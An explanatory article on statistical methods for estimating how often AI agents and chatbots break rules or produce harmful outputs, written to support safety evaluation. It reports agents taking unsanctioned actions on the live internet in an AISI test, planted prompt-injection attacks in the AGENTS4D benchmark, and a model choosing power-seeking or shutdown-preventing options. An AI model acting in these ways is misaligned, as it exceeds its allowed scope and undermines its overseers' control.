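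The more familiar formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives −0.3% to 6.3% for the same data. If there are no violations, it gives 0% to 0%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many observations are roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the CLT for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

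After a test with no violations, only the upper limit is in question, so the tester can put all of $\alpha$ there. The chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ and solving gives

$$q_U = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

If an agent completes 300 runs without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is 0.99%. For $n$ clean runs, the bound is approximately $3/n$. The 300 runs therefore barely rule out a rate of 1%, at which the agent would have a 63% chance of at least one violation in 100 independent runs. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and direct testing becomes impractical for much rarer violations.

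Some authors keep $\alpha/2$ in the formula even when the count is zero, which raises the bound for 300 clean runs to 1.22%. Anyone comparing published bounds should check which version each uses.

### What the 95% refers to

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use Clopper-Pearson limits as a PAC guarantee. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": the estimate is within a stated error of the truth ("approximately"), with a stated confidence ("probably"). A simple version comes from Hoeffding's inequality. An estimate from $n$ independent runs is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ if

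$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

A tester needs 18,445 runs to estimate the violation rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whatever the true rate is. The clean-run bound needs only about 300 runs because it is weaker, showing just that the rate is below 1%, and because it applies only if no violation occurs.

The 95% describes the testing procedure, not the particular agent. Suppose a lab tests 100 agents that all have a violation rate of exactly 1%. About five of them will complete 300 runs without a violation, and the lab will wrongly conclude that their rates are below 0.99%. The probability that this conclusion is wrong for an agent with no observed violations depends on how many agents with rates this high the lab tests, and the interval doesn't account for that.

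A PAC guarantee also covers only the conditions the tester sampled. Nazeri and colleagues study a chatbot's answers to one fixed prompt, so their bounds apply only to that prompt and the settings they tested. In their example, the chatbot gave no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at a temperature of 1. The guarantee also assumes every label is correct.

### Runs of the same task are not independent

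If the 300 clean runs consist of ten runs on each of 30 tasks, the bound of 0.99% may be far too low. If the agent always or never breaks the rule on a given task, repeating the task adds no information, so the bound depends only on the 30 tasks and is $1 - 0.05^{1/30}$, or 9.5%. The 9.5% bound holds however similar the repeated runs are, because an agent's violation rate per run can't be higher than the share of tasks on which ten runs would produce at least one violation.

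Statisticians measure the similarity with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if all tasks are equally risky and 1 if the agent always does the same thing on the same task. For $T$ tasks with $K$ runs each and an average violation rate $m$, the variance of the estimated rate is

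$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q) = \frac{m(1-m)}{TK}\,\bigl[1 + \rho(K-1)\bigr].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, traces it to Leslie Kish's work on surveys, where people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers.

*AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of agents that do office work. Zhou and colleagues made 328 test cases from 76 ordinary tasks by planting malicious instructions in user messages, files, web pages, tools or the agent's memory. They ran each case once on each of 20 combinations of model and agent software, and 4,461 of the 6,560 runs (68.0%) were unsafe. Every case contained an attack, so this is not the violation rate for ordinary office work.

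The benchmark also reports a conditional rate of 75.75%. Its denominator leaves out 128 inconclusive runs and 543 safe runs in which the agent had not demonstrably encountered or resisted the attack. Treating the remaining 5,889 runs as independent would give a 95% interval of 74.7% to 76.8%. Zhou and colleagues instead used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty. They drew 76 tasks at random with replacement, included all runs from each task drawn, recomputed the rate, and repeated this 5,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates ranged from 72.1% to 79.5%.

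This interval is more than three times as wide as the naive one, about what 510 independent runs would give. The implied within-task correlation is only about 0.14, but each task contributed about 77 runs, so the design effect is more than 11. The naive interval also excludes 72.0%, the rate Zhou and colleagues get when they weight every task equally instead of giving more weight to tasks with more cases.

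Zhou and colleagues' interval reflects both the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, because that variation affects each task's result, although they write that the interval doesn't reflect variation between repeated runs. But they ran each case only once per configuration, so their data can't show whether a particular unsafe outcome would happen again.

If the test contains no violations, neither does any resample, so resampling tasks again gives an interval from 0% to 0%. In that case, the tester should use the clean-run bound with the number of tasks as $n$. The interval also tends to be too narrow when there are few tasks. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as a common minimum for clustered standard errors, a related method.

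### More tasks or more repetitions?

The variance formula shows how to divide a fixed number of runs. Suppose the true violation rate is 10% and the tester can do 1,000 runs. The table gives the standard error of the estimated rate, in percentage points.

| Design | $\rho = 0.07$ | $\rho = 0.66$ | $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, 1 run each | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 tasks, 10 runs each | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
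| 10 tasks, 100 runs each | 2.7 | 7.7 | 9.5 |

The first column applies to the household agent that breaks the stove rule on 18% of evenings with an errand and 2% of the others. Although one risk is nine times the other, most of the variation is between runs of the same kind of evening, so repeating each task ten times loses little precision. Running ten tasks a hundred times each is a poor use of 1,000 runs in every column.

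The value 0.66 comes from a real agent, though for task success rather than violations. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, in two sessions of four. The agent failed all eight times on 83 tasks and succeeded all eight times on 10, so the outcome varied on only 35. Differences between tasks made up 66% of the total variance, and differences between runs of the same task made up the other 34%.

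In each session, the agent succeeded in about 19.5% of 512 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be 1.75 percentage points. The paper estimates that repeating the session on the same 128 tasks would change the score by about 1 point. By the variance formula, a session on 128 new tasks from the same population would have a standard error of about 3 points. The 1.75-point figure is therefore too high for checking whether an update changed the agent's behaviour on a fixed test set, and too low for predicting violations in deployment.

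*EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that scores the quality of voice agents' conversations on nine measures, found the opposite pattern. On all nine, scores varied more between repeated runs of one scenario than between scenarios, and the scenario explained at most 31% of the variance. Neither study measured violations, so a tester can't take $\rho$ from them and should estimate it with a small pilot that runs each task several times.

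Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a rule for when to stop adding repetitions. If $q_i$ is the violation rate on task $i$, the variance of the estimate can also be written as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q) = \frac{1}{T}\left(\mathrm{Var}(q_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[q_i(1-q_i)]}{K}\right).$$

More repetitions reduce only the second term, so they stop helping once it is small compared with the first. For the household agent, the two terms are equal at about 13 runs per kind of evening. For the coding agent, the first term is already larger with a single run. New tasks reduce both terms, but they can cost more to build than repetitions cost to run. Identifying which tasks are risky also requires repeated runs of each task.

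Tasks can also be related to each other. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and Miller found that the standard error tripled when he accounted for this. In a safety test, a developer might generate many similar tasks from one template. A tester should then resample templates rather than individual tasks.

### Stopping when the result looks good

The Clopper-Pearson interval assumes that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. Suppose a tester wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below 1%. The tester could do so with no violations in 299 runs, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628. An agent with a true rate of 1% has just under a 5% chance of passing whichever of these tests the tester chose beforehand.

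A tester might instead stop after 299 runs if there are no violations, continue to 473 if there are any, and continue to 628 if there are still too many. The same agent's chance of passing would then be 9.3%. If the tester could keep extending the test without limit, the agent would be certain to pass eventually.

Starting again is worse. If the tester responds to each failed test by making a change that has no effect and then running 300 new tests, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing all 300 at least once in ten attempts. The report may mention only the last set. If the change did improve the agent, the new runs are a fair test of the new version, but the reader still needs to know how many versions failed.

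*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) proposes that sampling stop once the estimates stabilize. In tests of chatbots, this happened after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. Stopping then saves money when failures are common, but it can mislead when they are rare. About 60% of the time, a prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful answer produces none in 50 attempts, so the estimate stays at zero and looks stable.

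A tester who wants to check the results early can divide the 5% error equally among, for example, three planned looks. This keeps the total error at or below 5%, but raises the requirement at the first look from 299 clean runs to 408. Another option is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid at every sample size, so the tester can stop at any time. These intervals are wider than a fixed-sample interval for the same number of runs.

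### When the judge makes mistakes

Testers often use a second language model to label runs, because reading thousands of them by hand is too expensive. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean runs that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose that the true violation rate is 1%, the sensitivity is 95% and the specificity is 98%. In 10,000 runs, the expected counts are:

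| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No violation | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The judge's labels give a violation rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and about two thirds of its flags are false. More runs don't fix this. Even with these 10,000 labels, a 95% interval would be about 2.6% to 3.3%, which excludes the true rate.

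If the tester knows the judge's sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, a simple formula converts the reported rate $r$ into an estimate of the true one:

$$\hat q = \frac{r - (1 - c)}{s + c - 1}$$

Here the estimated violation rate is $(0.0293 - 0.02)/0.93 = 1\%$. But a small error in the specificity changes this estimate a lot. With the same reported rate, the estimate would be 0.5% if the specificity were 97.5%, and 1.5% if it were 98.5%. To know the specificity to within half a percentage point, the tester needs about 3,000 clean runs with reliable labels.

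Having people review the flagged runs is usually cheaper. In the example, reviewing 293 runs would remove all 198 false alarms and leave an estimate of 0.95%. It would not find the five missed violations, so reviewers should also check a random sample of unflagged runs. Missed violations also weaken a clean result. If a judge flags nothing in 300 runs but detects only half of all violations, the upper bound on the true rate rises from 1% to 2%.

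Even with an accurate judge, the measured failure rate depends on which labels count as failures. Broadwater's judge labelled 9,000 answers from each of two models, Gemma and GPT-OSS. Gemma failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS when only harmful answers counted as failures (5.4% against 1.3%), and about eleven times as often when failing to refuse also counted (19.5% against 1.7%).

### A published count: 10 of 122 runs

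In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a count of real violations. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure the models' full abilities. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused harm.

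Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%) contained a violation, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. That calculation assumes the runs are independent and share one violation rate, but they came from seven models. Only two of those models took any of the 19 violating actions, Mythos 5 in nine runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Rate | Naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
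| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The overall rate depends on how many runs each model got. If every model had equal weight, the rate would be 3.4%, which is outside the naive interval.

Even the intervals for single models are too narrow. One agent left material online that later agents found and used, so some violations made others more likely. AISI also writes that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope, so the task was not the same in every run.

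Because of a violation, AISI terminated all runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, so any agent still working could not commit a violation later in its run. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid the actions that it identified and counted as violations in a later review, so the count doesn't measure how often agents break a rule they had been given.

The main limitation is that the 122 runs used one challenge on two simulated networks. For estimating how often these agents would behave this way on other tasks, the runs are closer to two observations than to 122. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. It is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. A rate for its testing as a whole would need to include those runs in the denominator, even where the behaviour did not occur.

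## Estimating violations too rare to appear in tests

Suppose that 0.1% of the queries sent to a chatbot each have a 1% chance of producing a harmful output, and that the other queries have almost none. The average probability is about 1 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 random queries has a 37% chance of including no risky ones. Even a risky query will get a harmless answer 99% of the time, so the whole test has only about a 1% chance of producing a harmful output. ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). At the same average probability, that many messages would produce about 25,000 harmful outputs a day.

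Ruling out a violation rate of 1 in 100,000 by direct testing takes about 300,000 queries without a violation. Several groups have tried to estimate such rates with fewer queries, mostly for harmful chatbot answers rather than violations by agents. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) divides these methods into those that average over prompts and those that estimate $p(x)$, the probability that the model answers one fixed prompt $x$ harmfully, where only the sampling is random.

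Many prompts have a small but nonzero $p(x)$. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. False alarms by the judge could inflate these shares. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, it would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of the requests. Olmo's 17.9% implies a much lower error rate, at least on that model's answers.

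### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test without a single harmful output still contains information, because some of its queries came closer to producing one than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast how high $p(x)$ will be for the riskiest query in a much larger deployment. The extrapolation is over prompts, and the randomness of sampling enters through $p(x)$. The method has six steps:

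1. Draw $m$ test queries, for example 1,000, from the same distribution as the deployment queries.
2. Estimate $p(x)$ for each query by sampling many answers. If only one exact text counts as harmful, multiply the model's probabilities for its tokens instead.
3. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
4. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, about 1 query in 1,000 should reach the highest score, 2 in 1,000 the second highest, and so on.
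5. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, where $S$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
6. For a deployment of $n$ queries, set $S = 1/n$, solve for $\psi$ and convert the result back to a probability.

If $Q(n)$ is the value of $p(x)$ that one query in $n$ exceeds, the fitted line implies

$$-\ln Q(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

Since $a$ is negative, $-\ln Q(n)$ falls as $n$ grows, following a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Suppose 1 test query in 100 has a $p(x)$ above one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a $p(x)$ above one in 10,000. As $n$ goes from 100 to 1,000, $-\ln Q(n)$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in $n$, 1 query in 10,000 will have a $p(x)$ above 0.2%, and 1 in 100,000 will have a $p(x)$ above 1.7%.

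The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods larger than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores are of the Gumbel type, for which $\ln S$ becomes nearly linear at high scores.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest $p(x)$ among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72%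 of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets one answer, which is closer to what a deployer wants to know. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, in an experiment that counted only one exact sentence per substance as harmful. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a telltale keyword. Forecasts of the highest $p(x)$ were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these probabilities were much larger and so easier to estimate.

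*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecast. The scores must stay close to the line up to deployment scale, and the test must include the kinds of queries that will be riskiest in deployment. The chatbot with the risky 0.1% can violate the second assumption. In the 37% of tests that miss every risky query, all ten points on the line come from nearly harmless queries, so the line may fit them perfectly without providing any information about the risky ones.

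Schwarzer and Niekum found such failures on real prompts. They took prompts labeled "toxic" from WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and forecast the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used a test of 250 prompts to make a forecast for 2,050 others, and it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though there were only about eight times as many prompts as in the test. Jones and colleagues checked deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, so the method's accuracy at billions of queries is unknown.

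Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model rather than the forecasting method. They train it so that a line fitted to a small random part of its training tasks correctly predicts the highest scores in the rest. In two artificial settings, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new tasks by factors of 14 to 60. The training set must be large enough to contain the rare inputs that a small test would miss.

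### Making rare events common

Importance sampling makes the rare event more common during the test and then corrects for the change. Let $P(y)$ be the probability of outcome $y$ under the original distribution, $G(y)$ its probability under the altered one, and $H(y) = 1$ if the outcome is harmful. Then

$$\sum_y P(y)\,H(y) = \sum_y G(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{G(y)}\,H(y),$$

so a tester can sample from $G$ and give each harmful outcome the weight $P(y)/G(y)$. Suppose the alteration raises every harmful outcome's probability by a factor of 10,000, and their total from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. A test of 1,000 samples will produce about 100 harmful outcomes, each with a weight of 1/10,000, which gives the correct estimate with a standard error of about 9.5%. Ordinary sampling would need about 11 million samples for the same precision.

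This works only if the alteration makes every important kind of harmful outcome more common. If two kinds are equally likely and the alteration raises the probability of only one, most estimates will be half the true probability. Very occasionally, an outcome of the other kind will appear with an enormous weight and make the estimate far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. The blog post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a method with a related problem, which extrapolates from mixtures of a model and an unsafe variant. In a comment, a reader imagined an unsafe variant that insults people with the word "numbskull" when the original model would have said "buffoon". Mixing in more of the unsafe variant never makes "buffoon" more likely, so the extrapolation misses it.

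Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied importance sampling to prompts. Their models had one, two or four layers and used greedy decoding, so all the randomness was in the prompts. Each prompt was a string of independently drawn tokens, such as English words or hexadecimal characters. The rare event, a harmless stand-in for bad behaviour, was the model outputting one particular token. Wu and Hilton measured the probabilities of these events with 4.3 billion random prompts and picked events with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls per estimate.

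Two methods alter the prompts. One considers each position separately and favours tokens that push the model towards the target output. The other changes one token at a time and favours prompts that score highly as a whole for the target output, so it can also use combinations of tokens. Both have to find prompts that trigger the event.

Such prompts may be practically impossible to find, which is why Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* calls for methods that do not need them. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a scrambled 256-bit code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash, about 1 in $2^{256}$, by treating the output as random.

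Their alternative is activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or its logits and reads the rare event's probability from that distribution. The more successful version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), works as follows:

1. Run the model on $n$ random prompts and record its activations just before the output.
2. Split each activation into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction chosen for the target token and one containing everything else.
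3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives $n^2$ synthetic activations.
4. Calculate the share of these that would make the model output the target token.

Splitting the activation from each of 65,536 prompts into two parts, then combining every first part with every second part, gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion. But this treats the two parts as independent, and they can depend on each other even if they are uncorrelated.

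In Wu and Hilton's comparison, importance sampling did best and QLD came second. But many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, where the scoring rule is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester who doesn't know the true probabilities cannot make this adjustment.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a scoring rule that accepts estimates of zero without such an adjustment. For the rarest events, importance sampling often failed to find a triggering prompt and returned zero. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated events' probabilities, most of all for the rarest ones.

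Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into more common stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance of being reached from the one before. At every stage, the method keeps the samples that came closest to the event, copies and varies them, and measures how many reach the next stage. Their version varies the activations rather than the prompts, so some of its samples may not correspond to any real prompt. *SCARCE* (2026) builds on a similar technique to estimate the chance of a safety violation per conversation turn when a given share of users is adversarial.

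The best method now depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a probability than to overestimate it. When the score treated the two errors about equally, splitting did best on two of the three models and tied with QLD on the other. When the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. The reference values are uncertain for the rarest events, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples. Parulekar and Liu present their method as a diagnostic tool rather than a way to certify safety, and they tested it only on Wu and Hilton's small models and single-token events.

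Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's answers to a fixed prompt. They make an unsafe version of the model by activation steering, adding a vector to its internal activations to push it towards harmful answers. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they can use the unsafe version for only the first few tokens, or mix its token probabilities with those of the original. Mixing also ensures that every answer the original could give remains possible.

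With 1,000 samples per request, most of the method's estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across all the tests, including those for flattery and invented facts, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. But this comparison can't validate the smallest estimates, because 10,000 ordinary samples will usually contain no harmful answer if the probability is well below 1 in 10,000.

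Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, even with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about similar prompts. To predict harm from new prompts, they combine their estimates for many requests with an extreme-value forecast like that of Jones and colleagues. They report that this method accurately predicts both average and worst-case harm.

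### Adding up the harmful branches

Nazeri and colleagues also have a method that involves no sampling error. For a fixed prompt, all possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path, and the probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful answers. The method covers only the randomness in how the model samples tokens, because the prompt is fixed.

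Nobody can compute the full sum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{640}$ sequences of 128 tokens. But the model produces only one answer at a time, so the probabilities of different answers add up, and none of them is negative. If $\Lambda$ is the set of all harmful answers and $F$ contains the ones found so far, then

$$\sum_{y \in F} P(y) \;\le\; \sum_{y \in \Lambda} P(y) = p(x).$$

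Any partial sum is therefore a sound lower bound, meaning it never exceeds the true probability. For example, if a search finds one harmful answer with a probability of 0.0005 and another with a probability of 0.0002, the probability of harm is at least 0.0007, whatever the rest of the tree contains. A 95% confidence interval, by contrast, has a 5% chance of missing the true probability.

If no later words can make a harmful beginning harmless, the search can stop at that beginning and add the probability of the whole branch, since every continuation is harmful. Counting the continuations separately as well would count the same probability twice. The stove rule meets this condition because nothing the agent does later can undo an absence of more than ten minutes. A judge that evaluates meaning may not meet it, because it might flag "First, get a gun" as harmful but accept the full answer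 if the next words are "is advice you should never follow".

Nazeri and colleagues guide the search with a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes 64 harmful example answers from 64 harmless ones. They repeatedly extend the partial answer that best combines high probability with activations pointing in the harmful direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search is less productive, but the bound still holds.

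They tested seven combinations of prompt and model with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. The table shows their results at temperature 1, with the choice at each step limited to the ten most likely tokens.

| Request | Model | Harmful share in sampling | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive, for authorised use | Phi-4 | 0% | 0% to 26.4% | $2.3 \times 10^{-14}$ |
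| Explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% to 5.2% | $4.3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% to 6.4% | $1.3 \times 10^{-17}$ |
| Wi-Fi hacking | Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% to 9.2% | $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Wi-Fi hacking | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 0.6% to 16.1% | $5.2 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Bank robbery | Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% to 10.2% | $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Bank robbery | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 2.4% to 20.7% | $4.2 \times 10^{-9}$ |

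In five of the seven cases, sampling found no harmful answers, but the tree search proved that they were possible. The comparison favours the tree search because 1,000 tokens allow very few sampled answers. The intervals imply only about 12 to 70 answers in those five cases.

The last row shows how weak the bound can be. Sampling found harmful answers 8.6% of the time, about 20 million times the tree's lower bound. The probability of harm is spread over a huge number of answers, each very unlikely. A particular 100-token answer has a probability of only 2 in 10 billion even if every token in it has a probability of 80%. The bound also depends on the search settings. For the bomb request to Llama 3.1 8B, allowing the 20 most likely tokens instead of 10 raised the bound from about $10^{-17}$ to $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

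A positive lower bound proves that the model can produce something the checker flags as harmful. For most of these prompts, the checker was a list of forbidden words, which would also flag a refusal that mentioned one of them. If the checker's labels are correct, the bound of $4.3 \times 10^{-7}$ means that 10 million repetitions of the prompt would produce at least four harmful answers on average.

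The search cannot certify that a model is safe, because that requires an upper bound on the probability of harm, and the harmful answers it finds give only a lower bound. A lower bound of four in a billion is consistent with a true probability of four in a billion or of 8.6%. If the search finds nothing, the bound is zero, which is consistent with any probability. In principle, the tree could also provide an upper bound, which is 1 minus the total probability of all the complete harmless answers found. But to show that the probability of harm is below one in a million, the search would have to find harmless answers with a combined probability of more than 99.9999%.

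### From single answers to agents

Jones and colleagues' most agent-like experiment used multiple-choice questions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which would, for example, increase its power or prevent its shutdown. On questions where no prompt in the test had raised the probability of the bad choice above 50%, forecasts of the highest probability any prompt would produce were off by 14 percentage points on average. However, the experiment did not test whether the model would carry out the actions it chose over many steps with real tools.

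If $h_t$ is the history of an agent's run up to step $t$, $a_t$ the agent's next action and $o_t$ the response from its tools and surroundings, the probability of the run is

$$\Pr(\text{run}) = \prod_t \underbrace{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}_{\text{model}}\;\underbrace{e(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)}_{\text{tools and surroundings}}.$$

A tester with full access to the model can calculate the first factor at each step. The second factor is usually unknown, because nobody knows the precise probability that a web page will be offline or that the owner will ask about a package.

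The generation-tree method needs both factors. A tester can replace the tools with a simulation that has known probabilities, but the bound then applies only to the simulation. Using a minimum for the unknown factor partly solves this. If an errand arrives on at least 10% of evenings, whatever the agent has done before, multiplying by 10% still gives a valid lower bound. The bound would still be tiny for a run of many thousands of tokens.

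Importance sampling needs less information. If an altered, less safe agent uses the same tools as the original, the second factor is the same for both and cancels out of the weight $P/G$, so the tester doesn't have to know how likely each tool response is. However, the weights become unstable in long runs. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A shift of one standard deviation in the sum of these logarithms changes the weight by a factor of about 5 after 1,000 tokens and about 7 million after 100,000.

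Altering the model also doesn't make rare tool responses more common. If a violation happens only when a payment system times out at the wrong moment, the tester must also make timeouts more frequent, and must know how often they really happen to correct the estimate. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. An agent's failures would be actions, so the test needs a well-isolated copy of the tools.

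Multilevel splitting could suit agents if the tester can save a run and restart it from the same point. Suppose an errand comes up while the pot is boiling on 20% of evenings, the agent then leaves with the stove on in 5% of those cases, and it stays out for more than ten minutes in 2% of those. The violation probability is 0.02%, so observing one violation would take thousands of ordinary runs. If the tester instead saved the runs that reached each stage and restarted from them, the estimate would require far fewer complete evenings. A tester can do this easily in a simulated kitchen, but cannot rewind a live website or a conversation with a real person.

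Extreme-value forecasting needs only a risk score for each task, not step probabilities. If the score is the probability of a violation, estimating it takes many runs per task, and 100 runs on each of 1,000 tasks is 100,000 runs. A measure of near misses would take fewer runs, such as the longest time the agent leaves a lit stove unattended. Schwarzer and Niekum used a similar score for a simple simulated agent that had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. They measured how far the agent's expected reward fell short of the best possible. They believe this was the first use of the forecasting method outside language models.

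Near misses help estimate the rate of violations only if violations are extreme versions of ordinary behaviour. If the household agent's absences range from two to nine minutes, their distribution may well predict how often one will exceed ten. But if the agent normally returns within five minutes and once in 10,000 evenings forgets the stove completely, the ordinary absences contain no information about that failure.

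## Using the agent's own confidence, and combining steps into a whole run

Repeated tests estimate how often an agent breaks a rule over many runs, but an owner who has just sent the household agent to the porch wants to know the risk in this run, given what the agent has done so far. Some evidence about that risk is easy to get from the agent itself. It can report its confidence, the model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and software can prompt it to make the same decision several times.

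Nearly all the research on these signals uses them to predict whether the agent will complete its task. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that current safety monitors either block an action or allow it, and lists monitors that output a calibrated probability of a violation as a research gap.

### Signals from the agent

The simplest method, which works with any model, is to ask the agent for its confidence as a percentage. Lin and colleagues did this at every step in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a limit of 50 steps per run. They used AUROC to measure how well the answers ranked runs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

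The stated probabilities of success had an AUROC of 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.293 for Llama-3.1-8B. A forecaster that knew only how many steps had passed got 0.755 and 0.768, because successful runs tend to finish early. Llama's figure is so far below chance that reversing its forecasts would have improved them. A likely reason is that its stated confidence became more and more inflated during a run, from 30 percentage points too high in the first ten steps to 83 points too high in the last ten, and the runs that last that long mostly fail. (On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, stated confidence did better against the step count.)

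Recalibration brought the calibration error of Llama's forecasts below 0.001, but the forecasts were still not useful. Their AUROC was 0.498, which is about chance, and their Brier score was the same as that of a constant 11% forecast.

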